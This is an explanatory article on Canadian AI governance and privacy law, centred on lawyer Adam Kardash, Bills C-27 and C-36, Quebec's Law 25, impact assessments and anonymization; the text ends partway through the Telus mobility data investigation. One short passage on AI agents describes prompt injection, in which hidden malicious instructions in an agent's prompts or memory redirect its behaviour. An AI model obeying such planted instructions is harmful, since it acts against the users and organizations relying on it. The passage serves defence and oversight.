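# Adam Kardash on preparing AI compliance and governance programs in Canadian organizations

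## Who Adam Kardash is and which rules Canadian organizations must plan for

Adam Kardash is a Canadian privacy lawyer in Toronto who co-chairs the privacy and data management group at Osler, Hoskin & Harcourt, a national business law firm. He also hosts many of the sessions in AccessPrivacy, the firm's series of workshops and monthly calls for privacy officers and in-house counsel. Since 2022, those sessions have repeatedly covered artificial intelligence and what an organization should have in place before it builds or buys an AI system. This is usually called an AI governance program, meaning the roles, policies, assessments, training and monitoring through which an organization controls how it develops and uses AI.

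Planning such a program in Canada is awkward because the country has no general AI statute. The federal government proposed one in 2022, but Parliament never passed it, and the government has since chosen a different approach. A Canadian firm therefore has to base its program on privacy law, older general laws that also apply to AI, and voluntary guidance. A new privacy bill is before Parliament.

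### A lawyer for organizations that hold data

Kardash has appeared before House of Commons committees on behalf of industry and data users. On 30 May 2017, he appeared before the ethics committee, which was reviewing Canada's private-sector privacy law, alongside the president of the Interactive Advertising Bureau of Canada, the trade association for online advertising (openparliament.ca, 2017). On 24 October 2023, he testified for the Canadian Anonymization Network (CANON), a not-for-profit whose members are large holders of data in business, government and health care. He told the committee that he had practised only privacy law for more than 20 years, and he mainly asked for a more workable legal definition of anonymized data (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2023).

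He also said he had acted in the federal privacy commissioner's investigation of mobile-phone location data that the Public Health Agency of Canada obtained from Telus during the pandemic. He did not say for which party. He praised the commissioner's office for its work on the investigation and stressed its finding that the agency had received no identifiable data.

Kardash advises the organizations that privacy law regulates, so he probably cares about certainty and about thresholds a business can meet. But he doesn't argue only for lighter rules in his testimony. He told the same committee that he saw no public policy reason to leave political parties outside privacy law. CANON also wanted extra safeguards, including notice to the commissioner and a binding agreement with the recipient, before a firm could disclose data without consent for "socially beneficial purposes".

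### The AI act that Parliament never passed

In 2023 the committee was considering Bill C-27, which the government had introduced on 16 June 2022. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* describes the bill's three parts. Two of them matter for an AI program. The Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) would have replaced the existing federal privacy rules for business, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have regulated AI systems directly. The third part would have created a tribunal for privacy cases.

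AIDA's core duties fitted into a few short sections. A firm responsible for an AI system in interprovincial or international trade would first have had to assess whether the system was "high-impact". If it was, the firm would have had to

- set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output
- monitor whether people followed those measures and whether the measures worked
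- keep records describing the measures in general terms
- publish a plain-language description of the system, covering its intended use, its outputs and the mitigation in place
- notify the minister as soon as feasible if use of the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

The record-keeping duty was slightly broader than the others, since a firm that decided its system was not high-impact would still have had to record its reasons.

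The bill as tabled left the definition of "high-impact" to regulations, along with how to carry out the assessment, much of the detail of the mitigation and monitoring measures, and the scheme of monetary penalties. A compliance officer reading the bill in 2022 could see the outline of a program but could not tell which of the company's systems would fall under it.

Witnesses at the October 2023 hearing disagreed about whether this was acceptable. Daniel Therrien, the federal privacy commissioner from 2014 to 2022, called the AI part "brief, even skeletal" but thought that was defensible for such a fast-changing technology, provided the act itself recognized fundamental rights. David Fraser, a privacy lawyer at McInnes Cooper, wanted AIDA split off into its own bill. He objected to its exemption for government but wanted it to exempt research and development, because he thought a system poses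 no real risk until it reaches the public. He also doubted that the federal Parliament had the power to regulate a small company using AI within one province. Kardash testified about the CPPA and offered no view on AIDA at that hearing.

In the autumn of 2023, the responsible minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that named classes of high-impact systems, including those used in hiring, in deciding who receives a service, and in processing biometric information. Parliament had not adopted them when Bill C-27 died on 6 January 2025, as prorogation ended the session (Gowling WLG, 2026), so AIDA's duties never took effect. The writer infers that these duties are still a fair checklist, because a firm that keeps an inventory of its systems, records its reasons and watches for harm will be better placed under most of the laws that do apply.

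### What binds a private firm in December 2026

The starting point is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the federal private-sector privacy law. It covers personal information that an organization collects, uses or discloses in commercial activity, as well as employee information in federally regulated businesses such as banks and airlines. It has no chapter on AI, but its ordinary rules on consent, purpose and safeguards apply if a model's training data, prompts or outputs include information about an identifiable person. Kardash pointed the committee to one of those rules, subsection 5(3), under which an organization may handle personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. He was answering a question about children's data, so applying the rule to AI is an inference, though a straightforward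 one.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) oversees PIPEDA largely as an ombudsman. It investigates and makes recommendations, but it cannot impose administrative penalties.

Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec have their own private-sector privacy statutes, which displace PIPEDA for much activity inside those provinces. Quebec's is the most demanding for AI. Since the 2021 reform known as Law 25, a firm that makes a decision about someone exclusively by automated means must tell that person and, on request, explain the reasons and main factors behind the decision. It must also let the person put their case to a staff member who can review the decision. The reform requires an impact assessment, a documented review of purposes, risks and safeguards, for new information systems that involve personal information. Quebec's regulator can impose fines. In *Bridging the Gap*,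 slides for a 2026 panel, Gratton, Kosseim and colleagues describe Law 25 as "a de facto AI governance framework". Éloïse Gratton, who now co-chairs Osler's privacy group with Kardash, more broadly treats privacy regulators as the country's de facto AI regulators in *My speaking notes for the IAPP 2026 panel* (2026). Kardash took no part in that panel.

An AI system can do damage without mishandling personal information, so privacy law does not cover every harm. Human rights legislation covers some of the rest. An employer or lender that discriminates on a prohibited ground breaks the law whether the decision came from a manager or a model. Consumer protection and competition law govern misleading statements to customers. Negligence law applies as well. In 2024, for example, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger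 about bereavement fares.

A few rules do name AI. Since 1 January 2026, Ontario employers with 25 or more employees have had to disclose in public job postings any use of AI to screen, assess or select applicants. The federal banking regulator's guideline on model risk covers machine learning and applies from May 2027. These rules vary by province and industry, so two firms using the same software may need different compliance programs.

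### The AI for All strategy and Bill C-36

Since AIDA's death, federal policy has put adoption first. Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. Its three pillars are building trust, creating opportunities and reinforcing Canadian sovereignty. MLT Aikins' *Canada's new AI strategy and OPC Annual Report* (2026) lists its targets as $200 billion in additional economic growth and 250,000 AI-related jobs over five years, and a rise in AI adoption from roughly 12% to 60% by 2034. The strategy puts no legal duty on private firms, but if even half the adoption target is met, many organizations that have never assessed an AI system will soon have to.

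The legal counterpart came eleven days later. Bill C-36, introduced on 15 June 2026, would repeal the privacy part of PIPEDA and put the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act in its place. There is no companion AI act this time. Osler's *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026), a guide to which Kardash and 17 colleagues contributed, describes the new act as substantially similar to the CPPA. Several of its provisions would bear directly on an AI program:

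- Every organization would need a privacy management program, as an express statutory duty.
- Individuals could ask for an explanation of an automated decision and contest it in writing.
- Information that an organization infers about an identifiable person would expressly count as personal information.
- A firm would have to carry out a privacy impact assessment before sending personal information outside Canada, which would catch many uses of foreign AI services.

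The maximum administrative penalty would be $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue, whichever is higher, and the maximum fine for offences would be $25 million or 5%. A new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would take over private-sector privacy oversight from the OPC. It would also administer Bill C-34, a separate online safety proposal that covers chatbots as well as social media.

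Bill C-36 differs from what Kardash asked for in 2023. He was "fully in favour" of a separate tribunal because he thought penalties in the hundreds of millions of dollars required more procedural fairness. The bill creates no tribunal. It leaves reviews to members of the Commission other than the one who investigated, with an appeal to the Federal Court. He saw no need to define a child by age, and the bill sets the line at 18. Federal political parties are still not subject to comprehensive privacy rules. His testimony is good evidence of what an experienced adviser to large organizations wants from the law, but it has been less accurate as a forecast of the law. His firm, Osler, has also made inaccurate forecasts. *Canada's 2026 privacy priorities*, a report it published in December 2025, predicted a companion bill creating a tribunal.

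Bill C-36 is not yet law. In the summer of 2026, the bill's official record, Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026), listed it at second reading in the House of Commons, with no debate held. It was still undecided when Parliament returned in September, according to Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*. Even if the bill passes quickly, its rules might not take effect quickly. Karadeglija (2026), in *Ottawa's new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028*, reported that timetable for the rules on using someone's personal data to set the price they see. Two earlier attempts at the same reform died, in 2021 and 2025. This is again inference, but the sensible course is to build to PIPEDA and Law 25 now and use Bill C-36 as a guide to where the federal rules are probably heading.

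### How much of the AI advice is Kardash's own

Mondaq, a site that republishes law-firm articles, lists 14 items under Adam Kardash's name between February 2023 and July 2026. Only three are mainly about AI: a roundtable on AIDA, a webinar on data, intellectual property and privacy issues in emerging AI, and an analysis of the government's proposed amendments to AIDA. A fourth, the December 2025 report, covers AI alongside open banking and data sovereignty. It had six authors, so a listing under Kardash's name does not mean he was the sole or even the main author.

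In much of his visible work on AI, Kardash hosts or interviews other people. In July 2022, six weeks after the government tabled Bill C-27, he hosted a call about the bill with Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa. Kardash (2022) summarizes the call in *Bill C-27 and data legislative reform (webinar)*. In June 2025 he interviewed Bojana Bellamy, president of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a privacy think tank, on subjects including the governance of AI agents.

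In the most substantial of these sessions, on 23 October 2025, Kardash and Gratton co-chaired a two-hour online workshop on safe AI systems and public trust. It took place during a short public consultation on the national AI strategy by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department behind AIDA. The announcement, *Safe AI systems and public trust* (Gratton, 2025), described a moderated discussion among experts, with questions and recommendations from the audience. It named four invited observers from the government's AI Strategy Task Force, including Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the Canadian AI company Cohere. Osler later confirmed that the organizers had sent ISED the recording, as planned. The workshop therefore provided input to federal policy as well as training for privacy officers, though the submission is not evidence that it changed the strategy.

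ISED published the results of the consultation in early February 2026. On 11 March, Kardash moderated a call about them, with Scassa and Jaxson Khan, chief executive of the consultancy Aperture AI, as the panellists. Osler's *AccessPrivacy Monthly Call* (2026) credits the insights to the two guests, so their opinions should not be attributed to Kardash.

Four kinds of evidence therefore need to be kept apart. Kardash's own statements are the best evidence of what he thinks, and the fullest of them come from the 2023 hearing. A session he chaired suggests which questions he considers worth an audience's time, but not how he would answer them. Osler's publications give the firm's position, which he presumably shares where he is a named contributor, but outsiders can't tell which sentences are his. Any application of his remarks about privacy law to AI is the writer's inference.

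Kardash came closest to discussing AI at the hearing when Francesco Sorbara, a Liberal member, asked whether the legislation could keep up with changes in privacy and AI. Kardash answered that its technologically neutral drafting would let practices evolve, and added that Canada's privacy regime is fundamentally based on accountability. Step-by-step guidance on AI comes mostly from his colleagues. For example, François Joli-Coeur, a partner in Osler's Montréal office, covers the risks of AI agents and the need for careful rollout and monitoring in *Artificial intelligence and privacy* (2026). On AI agents, he was reporting what another speaker, Frédérique Horwood, had told a conference.

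## Extending a privacy program to cover AI

Kardash's most useful statement for anyone planning an AI program is that Canada's privacy regime, though often called consent-based, is fundamentally "an accountability-based regime". He said this to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in 2023, in the same answer in which he praised technology-neutral drafting. He thought Canada had led other countries with this model.

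The answer fits only the privacy half of Bill C-27, although the question mentioned AI. AIDA was not built on individual consent, so the contrast between consent and accountability makes sense only for the CPPA and the law it would have replaced. Applying that contrast to AI systems here is an inference.

### What accountability already requires

Accountability, the first of the ten principles in PIPEDA's schedule, makes an organization responsible for the personal information it controls and for being able to show how it complies. The organization must name someone who answers for compliance. It must also adopt procedures to protect information, respond to complaints, train its staff and explain its policies. It stays responsible for data it sends to a vendor for processing, and must secure a "comparable" level of protection by contract or other means. These duties are the same whether an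 employee, ordinary software or a language model processes the information.

Others emphasize consent. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, writes that PIPEDA "rests heavily on consent". Osler's guide to Bill C-36, to which Kardash contributed, likewise treats consent as the primary authority for processing personal information. This is compatible with an emphasis on accountability. A firm needs consent, or an exception to it, to use the information at all, while accountability determines who must answer for the use and prove that it was lawful. An AI program is mostly accountability work, and a company that lacks lawful authority for its training data is breaking the law even if it has an excellent committee.

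The new bill, House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), would change how accountability is enforced more than what it requires. It again puts accountability first among an organization's obligations. According to Gowling WLG, the mandatory privacy management program would cover the protection of information, complaints and requests, staff training and explanatory materials, which is very close to what PIPEDA's schedule lists now. Under the bill, however, the regulator could demand to see the program without grounds for suspicion, and could penalize a firm that had no program. Osler notes that the commissioner could not use findings from such a review to start a complaint or an audit unless the firm had wilfully disregarded the recommended corrections.

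### Osler's guidance and Kardash's part in it

Osler's fullest advice on AI is *AI in Canada* (2025), a legal guide dated 10 September. It lists three technology partners, Simon Hodgett, Sam Ip and Michael Fekete, as contacts, credits no individual authors and does not mention Kardash. An earlier article under Kardash's byline, *Effective digital governance requires close collaboration* (2021), summarizes a call he hosted with Teresa Scassa. It is mainly about co-operation between federal and provincial governments. It raises a few open questions about AI, such as how courts will treat the foreseeability of harm, but contains no advice on building a program.

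Osler arranged the 2025 guide by legal topic and listed tasks under each topic without putting them in sequence. The order used here, like most of the signs of failure, is therefore inferred from how the tasks depend on each other.

A second source helps with the structure. For CIPL's *Building Accountable AI Programs* (2024), the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, whose president Kardash interviewed in 2025, studied 20 organizations, including Google, Mastercard and Microsoft. It sorted their AI practices under the same seven headings it had used for privacy programs in 2020:

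- leadership and oversight
- risk assessment
- policies and procedures
- transparency
- training and awareness
- monitoring and verification
- response and enforcement

The headings carried over easily, which is some evidence that a privacy program can include an AI program. But CIPL chose organizations it already regarded as committed to responsible AI, and it relied on their interviews and documents. Its findings describe what large, well-funded companies report doing, but don't show that the practices prevent harm.

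### From a named executive to a ranked list of systems

An organization has to make someone accountable for AI before it can organize the work. Because of PIPEDA, it already has a privacy officer with a reporting line who is used to asking difficult questions. That officer usually can't stop a product launch that raises no privacy issue, so the program also needs an executive who can, supported by a committee. Osler recommends giving human resources, legal and IT staff a clear role in procurement and vendor negotiations as well as in governance. Including security staff and the business unit that will use the system would also be sensible. The committee is probably doing little governing if it has never delayed or refused anything, or if it hears about systems only after procurement has signed the contract.

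The committee then needs a list of the AI systems the organization uses. Osler tells firms to identify every law that applies to their AI systems. It doesn't explicitly tell them to keep an inventory, but they can't identify the laws that apply to systems they don't know about. Most privacy teams have a map of where personal information is kept and why, which will serve as a first draft. It will leave out tools that handle no personal information, AI features that vendors have added to software the firm bought years ago, and tools that staff have started using on their own. The firm should be able to find many of these by checking purchasing records and expense claims, and by surveying staff with a promise not to punish them for their answers.

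Each entry needs at least an owner, a purpose, a vendor, the data involved and the people affected. If there are gaps, an Ontario employer may not know that its recruiting software ranks applicants, and will then leave a legally required disclosure out of its job postings.

The next step is to sort the list by risk. Privacy teams grade their work by the sensitivity and volume of the information, which is still useful. For AI, CIPL found that organizations assess the specific use rather than the technology. This seems right, since the same language model can edit a memo or rank job applicants. A firm should also ask how much the result matters to the person affected, whether someone checks it before it takes effect, and whether anyone can undo a mistake. Companies with customers abroad need another column for foreign rules, because the European Union's AI Act may class a system as high-risk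 even when no Canadian law singles it out.

Joli-Coeur, citing a conversation with Frédérique Horwood, a senior lawyer at Cohere, notes that people often see most business uses of AI as low to moderate risk. If so, sorting systems by risk lets a small team focus on the few that could do serious damage. Osler advises public bodies to begin with uses like editing a draft that someone will review anyway, and to offer tools to the public only later, an approach private firms could also take. The sorting has failed if nearly every system lands in the same tier, or if a tool the committee approved for one purpose is being used for another without a new review.

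### Policies, vendors and training

Existing privacy policies cover who may see personal information and how long to keep it. An AI policy has to cover what staff put into a system and what they do with the results. Osler's guide already contains much of this content, spread over several chapters. Employers should tell staff not to enter confidential or personal information into AI tools. Staff should never prompt a model to re-identify de-identified data (data that has no direct identifiers but could still be linked to someone) or use one to write fake reviews.

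If several competitors use the same algorithm to set prices, it can become the hub of what competition lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, so Osler warns against giving a third-party pricing tool competitively sensitive information. An ordinary privacy policy would not cover this risk. Policies also fail when they are too strict, because a flat ban on AI tends to push staff onto personal accounts that the firm cannot monitor.

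Osler expects most companies to buy AI rather than build it, so much of the program has to work through contracts. The privacy team's standard terms on security, confidentiality and breach notice are a good base. Osler would add terms on who owns or may use each component, what the vendor may do with the customer's data and queries, accuracy and bias testing, reliability, and changes in the law. It would also distinguish the risks of the system from the risks of its outputs when dividing liability.

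The data clause probably deserves the hardest bargaining. Under Bill C-36, a service provider that used a client's information for other purposes would take on the full duties of an accountable organization. That would presumably include a vendor that trained its own general model on client records. The bill would also raise the required level of protection from "comparable" to "equivalent".

Contracts can't shift every risk, though. Osler warns that users of AI may find it hard to shift liability for human rights breaches to the provider. According to Joli-Coeur, Horwood makes suppliers responsible for the quality and origin of training data, built-in safeguards and technical documentation, and buyers responsible for configuring the tool, managing the data they share with it and monitoring it. Horwood works for a supplier, and a buyer with bargaining power may want more help with monitoring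 than that division implies. Buyers often discover that a contract is weak when the vendor changes the model. They hear about the change from their own customers, then find they have no right to advance notice, logs or new tests.

Training is the easiest step to reuse, since PIPEDA already requires it and the courses and attendance records exist. The new part is teaching people how to verify an AI system's answer, when to distrust it and whom to tell. People who review automated decisions need this most, because their review protects nobody if they always agree with the system. The share of outputs that reviewers overturn is easy to track. If it stays at zero for several months, the system could be excellent, but it is more likely that reviewers aren't checking the outputs carefully.

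### Monitoring, incidents and records

A privacy program already has a process for breaches. Under PIPEDA, a firm must report a breach that creates a real risk of significant harm, notify the people affected and keep a record of every breach. The firm can reuse its contact list, severity scale and draft notices for AI incidents. But a process that starts only when information gets out would miss AI incidents that expose no data, such as a false promise of a refund, a run of unexplained rejections or a drop in accuracy after an update. Osler therefore recommends regular risk assessments to monitor performance, and bias tests throughout a system's life.

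AI agents need closer monitoring because they act across several connected systems. Joli-Coeur describes two of the main dangers. In prompt injection, someone changes an agent's behaviour by hiding malicious instructions in its prompts or memory. In a cascading failure, one fault or attack spreads through the systems the agent can reach. Someone on call should therefore have the authority and the technical means to switch an agent off. When monitoring fails, customer service has often known about the problem for weeks but filed the complaints under billing and never told the committee.

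The last step, keeping records, in practice runs alongside all the others. Privacy teams already document purposes, consents and breaches. For AI, Osler recommends documenting design, testing and deployment as well, which an organization will need if it has to defend a claim. It also advises keeping enough information to answer a person who asks about a decision. Models change, so the file should show which version was running and when. One way to check the records is to see whether the team can establish, within a day or two, which version produced a decision from six months ago, what data it used, and who approved that use.

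### The tribunal debate and the size of penalties

Kardash said that, in his personal view, a separate privacy tribunal was needed because penalties in the hundreds of millions of dollars called for more procedural fairness. Penalties could be that large. Under the CPPA's 3% ceiling on administrative penalties, which Bill C-36 keeps, a company with revenue of $10 billion would face a maximum penalty of $300 million. The 3% ceiling replaces the fixed $10 million ceiling once revenue passes about $333 million.

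Daniel Therrien, the former privacy commissioner, thought a tribunal would duplicate the expert work of the commissioner's office and add delay. He knew of no other jurisdiction with a similar body. He said that in joint investigations the federal office would have to wait for the tribunal's approval while its counterparts' orders had already taken effect, and that Canadians would wait longer for protection than people elsewhere. He responded to the concern that one office would be both investigator and judge by saying that many administrative tribunals already have both roles, keep them separate internally and answer to the courts.

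The other lawyers did not fully agree with Kardash. David Fraser also wanted an independent decision-maker, but thought the Federal Court could fill that role and that a new tribunal would take years to set up. Éloïse Gratton, then at another firm, feared that a tribunal would damage the informal dialogue between businesses and the commissioner's office, and that it might add risk for companies working with flexible rules.

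Therrien has the stronger argument on delay, as even Fraser conceded. Kardash's point about fairness is serious, but it is a better argument for independent review of large penalties than for a new institution. Bill C-36 takes roughly this middle course by providing for review and appeal without a tribunal.

For a compliance officer, what the decision-maker will read matters more than who the decision-maker is. The rest of this paragraph is inferred from Osler's account of the bill. Evidence of due diligence and reasonable efforts to mitigate the effects would both be factors in setting a penalty. A firm can't create convincing evidence of diligence after the event, so it needs dated records of what it knew, what it tested, who approved the system and what it fixed. Some record-keeping failures would themselves lead to penalties, including failure to record the firm's purposes for collecting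 personal information.

Penalties are a poor guide to priorities, however. Osler's list of contraventions that could lead to an administrative penalty does not include failing to explain an automated decision or failing to assess privacy risks before sending data abroad, though the regulator could still order a firm to comply. A firm that ranked its work by potential fines would leave the explanations until last, although they may be what an affected person needs most.

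Records can also hurt the organization that keeps them, because investigators could order it to produce them. A logged warning that nobody acted on would look worse than an unintentional gap in the records, so every finding should have an owner and a deadline. Osler also advises settling questions of privilege, meaning which documents a firm may lawfully withhold, before using an outside impact assessment tool.

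Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) puts the expected start of Bill C-36 at about 2030, but a system that a company buys this year may still be in use then.

### What a privacy program misses

Only two of the sixteen topic chapters in Osler's AI guide are about privacy. Most of the others deal with harms that a privacy team could easily overlook. A model may reproduce a substantial part of a copyrighted work from its training data and expose the company using it to an infringement claim, even if the work contains no personal information. A chatbot may give dangerous instructions for repairing a heater. A medical device that relies on machine learning may fail even if its patient data stays secure, which is why Health Canada asks manufacturers for evidence of safety and effectiveness. Constantine Karbaliotis, who chaired an AI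 compliance conference for Osgoode Hall Law School's professional development arm (OsgoodePD), says in its *Public sector institutions playing catch up on AI compliance* that AI now touches almost every privacy issue but also affects copyright, competition and public safety.

Skills are another problem. A privacy officer can read a vendor's answers to a questionnaire, but may not be able to tell whether an error rate is acceptable or whether a bias test used a fair sample. Osler's advice includes adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and checks on whether attackers could infer personal information from a model, but few lawyers can do either. Privacy habits can also get in the way. A privacy team learns to collect as little data as possible, but to test a hiring model for racial bias, an employer may need data on race that it has avoided holding.

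The usual reply is that a firm can keep the structure of its privacy program and bring in other experts. CIPL reports that organizations find AI governance works best when it draws on several disciplines, including data protection, information security and human rights. Osler leaves the choice open, advising firms to develop a comprehensive AI governance program "and/or" enhance their privacy program. The IAPP, the main professional association for privacy officers, held a session on this transition in health care at its Toronto symposium in May 2026. The session description, *Demonstrable Accountability* (2026), urged companies to move "beyond traditional privacy and data management programs" while evolving the frameworks they already had.

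This reply is convincing if the added experts have real authority, but not if projects must still pass the privacy questionnaire to reach them. The first question on many such forms is whether a project uses personal information, and a "no" ends the review, so an engineer would never see the heater chatbot. An AI review should start with what the system does and who could be hurt if it goes wrong. A small firm may have no engineer to consult, so it would have to pay for outside testing or choose simpler uses. It could start from the Canadian standard on ethical AI for small and medium organizations that Osler lists among its resources.

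## Assessing a proposed use of AI and the data behind it

Once a company knows which AI systems it has, it must decide which uses should go ahead and record each decision in an impact assessment. No Canadian law sets out a full procedure for AI. The order below is an inference from privacy guidance, and Kardash did not propose it.

1. Describe the purpose and the people it affects.
2. Establish whether the data could identify anyone.
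3. Test whether the use is necessary and proportionate.
4. Identify the possible harms.
5. Choose safeguards.
6. Decide who approves the use.
7. Set a date for review.

Kardash has testified in detail about the second step, assessing identifiability. This step has the largest legal consequences because privacy law doesn't apply to data that cannot identify anyone.

### When an assessment is mandatory

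Quebec imposes the clearest duty. Its Law 25 requires a firm to carry out a privacy impact assessment before it acquires, develops or overhauls an information system that handles personal information. A firm would normally need an assessment before buying an AI tool that processes customer emails, or before rebuilding an old system around a language model. It also needs one before sending personal information outside Quebec. Many AI services run on servers elsewhere, so one purchase can trigger both duties.

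PIPEDA does not expressly require an assessment. Daniel Therrien, the former privacy commissioner, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in 2023 that the law should require one. When an MP asked which of the OPC's rejected recommendations mattered most, he chose this requirement. A firm under PIPEDA must still be able to show that its purpose is appropriate, which is hard to do without a written analysis.

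The OPC expects federal departments to consider whether a measure is necessary for a specific need, whether it is likely to work, whether the loss of privacy is proportionate, and whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same end. The *Canadian Assessment Framework* (2017), a guide for private firms, borrows these questions, which come from a Supreme Court test for limits on Charter rights.

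One document can combine a privacy impact assessment, an algorithmic assessment and an ethical assessment. The privacy assessment deals only with personal information. The algorithmic assessment examines a system's decisions, including its errors and biases, whatever data it uses. The ethical assessment covers whether the organization should proceed at all, even if the law allows it. If an employer wants software to score video interviews, the privacy assessment would cover whether the employer needs the recordings, and the algorithmic assessment would check whether the software marks down applicants with certain accents. The ethical assessment would address whether software should be judging an applicant's personality.

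### An early Canadian model

The *Canadian Assessment Framework* came from the Information Accountability Foundation, a research organization based in Texas. The OPC funded the work, which the Information Accountability Foundation's *Big Data Assessment for Canadian Private Sector Organizations Project* (2017) describes as a way to decide whether big data projects are "legal, fair, and just". According to the IAPP, the foundation planned to develop it with 20 Canadian companies. The framework predates today's generative AI, but its questions about data analytics apply to most machine learning. It rests on five values:

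- Beneficial: the project has defined benefits that justify the risks to individuals.
- Progressive: the results are materially better than a less data-intensive method would give.
- Sustainable: the findings will stay useful for a reasonable time, and the data will remain available.
- Respectful: the use fits the context in which the data originated.
- Fair: the results do not discriminate, even indirectly.

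Fairness is especially relevant to AI because, as the *Canadian Assessment Framework* points out, analytics can predict race or religion even if no field in the data records it.

The framework also separates "thinking with data" (looking for patterns) from "acting with data" (using those patterns in ways that affect people). A firm that assessed only the first stage must start a new assessment before the second. For AI, the two stages correspond roughly to training a model and deploying it, though that comparison is an inference. The framework produces no score, so decision makers have to weigh the answers themselves. However, it requires that benefits to the individual outweigh those to the organization, which is a demanding rule for a business to apply to its own projects.

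That difficulty prompted much of the criticism of such frameworks. In its *Speaking Notes for PIPEDA review* (2017), the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association suspected that business liked ethical frameworks mainly as "a compensation for a system in which consent is being eroded". Drew McArthur, then British Columbia's acting privacy commissioner, said in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #48 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* that his office had never seen a valid use of information for which an organization could not obtain consent. Martin Abrams, the foundation's executive director, told the IAPP that he too worried about "corporate paternalism", and he relied on regulators to oversee firms' judgments. The framework is therefore best treated as an addition to consent, and its questionnaire includes a question about whether consent or other legal authority exists.

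The Information Accountability Foundation's next project examined who should carry out these assessments. Its *Comprehensive Assessment Oversight Dialog* (2018) took university research ethics boards as its model and began from the concern that businesses would put their own interests first. It concluded that large organizations could set up internal ethical data review boards, with a common standard and transparency about process and results, but acknowledged that this might not work for smaller firms. World Privacy Forum's *Ethical Data Review Board Models* (2018) announced the group's participation in a meeting on such boards in Toronto that February.

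Kardash has a documented connection to the foundation, but not to the framework. Osler's *PIPEDA, Ethics and the Use of Data Beyond Individuals' Imaginations* (2015) announced that Kardash, then co-lead of AccessPrivacy, would moderate a workshop with Abrams on 4 December 2015 about using PIPEDA's accountability principles to show that a use of data is ethical. The framework appeared more than a year later and lists no participants. The foundation's summaries of the two projects do not mention Kardash or AccessPrivacy, so the workshop is evidence only of a shared interest.

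### When data stops being personal

Bill C-27 would have excluded anonymized data from the CPPA. Data would have counted as anonymized only if an organization had "irreversibly and permanently" modified it, following generally accepted best practices, to ensure that nobody could identify an individual from it, directly or indirectly. The act would still have covered de-identified data, which has lost only its direct identifiers.

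In October 2023, Kardash testified for CANON before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. He called the test for anonymized data "practically unworkable" because it ignored context. CANON proposed adding "reasonably foreseeable risk in the circumstances" to the definition. Under that wording, for example, a table of health records might count as anonymized on a secure server open to three analysts but not on a public website.

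Khaled El Emam, a University of Ottawa professor who testified beside him, said that experts treat anonymization as risk management. Good practice can make the risk of re-identification very small but never zero, he said, so anonymization could not meet a literal reading of "irreversibly."

Kardash also argued for consistency with other laws. CANON's brief cited at least 12 statutes that already took context into account, including Quebec's Law 25 and Ontario's health privacy act. Quebec's definition also contains the word "irreversibly", but the test is whether that result is reasonably foreseeable in the circumstances. Without the amendment, a company could have met Quebec's standard and failed the federal one with the same dataset. This is a good argument for matching the wording, although the number of statutes doesn't show how well they protect people.

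He said everyone in CANON's consultations had accepted the change. More than 100 people attended its workshop, but CANON's members are large data custodians, so this is weak evidence that the people described in the data would agree.

Kardash also warned of "reticence risk", which he defined as the risk of not doing anything. He said unclear definitions create uncertainty, which leads organizations to leave useful data unused. A hospital might refuse to share records with researchers, for instance, because its lawyers cannot tell whether the records are anonymized. The *Canadian Assessment Framework* had already listed reticence risk among the risks to weigh. It belongs in an assessment because patients can lose out when research isn't done. But none of the witnesses estimated how much work Canadian organizations had abandoned for this reason, and a firm that cites reticence risk should have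 to support it with as much evidence as it would require for a claim of harm.

### The case for stricter protection

At the committee's next meeting, Brenda McPhail of McMaster University made the opposing case, arguing that Bill C-27 had weakened the definition of de-identified data (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #92 for Industry, Science and Technology*). The definition in its predecessor, Bill C-11, had covered indirect identifiers, such as a postal code and gender that together point to one person. *Minding Your Business* (2022), a report from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, also recommended returning to the C-11 definition.

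McPhail also objected to letting companies treat anonymization as deletion, because people who asked a company to delete their information would not expect it to anonymize the records and keep using them. Her broadest concern was oversight, since the OPC could no longer inspect how a company had processed anonymized data once that data fell outside the act. She thought identifying people from anonymized data should be impossible, although she accepted that re-identification by combining datasets was unlikely.

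Oversight is the hardest of these points for CANON to answer. El Emam counted contracts and access controls as part of anonymization, but they protect people only while someone maintains them. McArthur warned in 2017 that better algorithms might eventually re-identify any de-identified data. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #62 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, Kardash, speaking for the online advertising industry, answered that year that existing law already barred unauthorized re-identification, but such a ban helps only if someone can detect violations.

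Parliament could still have struck a compromise between the two sides by adopting CANON's risk-based definition and letting the OPC inspect the methods and controls behind it. That would have given companies a standard they could meet and answered McPhail's concern about unchecked claims.

### The Telus mobility data

A federal investigation had already tested the contextual approach. During the pandemic, the Public Health Agency of Canada used location data to study how people moved around the country. Some of the data came from Telus's cell towers, and some came from phone apps through a company called BlueDot. The OPC received 12 complaints alleging secret collection of data from 33 million devices. The agency said it had relied on data from just under 14 million people.

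The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into the collection and use of de-identified mobility data* (2023) describes how Telus protected the data on 9 million devices held on its platform. Telus removed the direct identifiers or scrambled them with a one-way function before outsiders could use the data. Federal analysts could view some individual-level records on the platform but could download only aggregated results.

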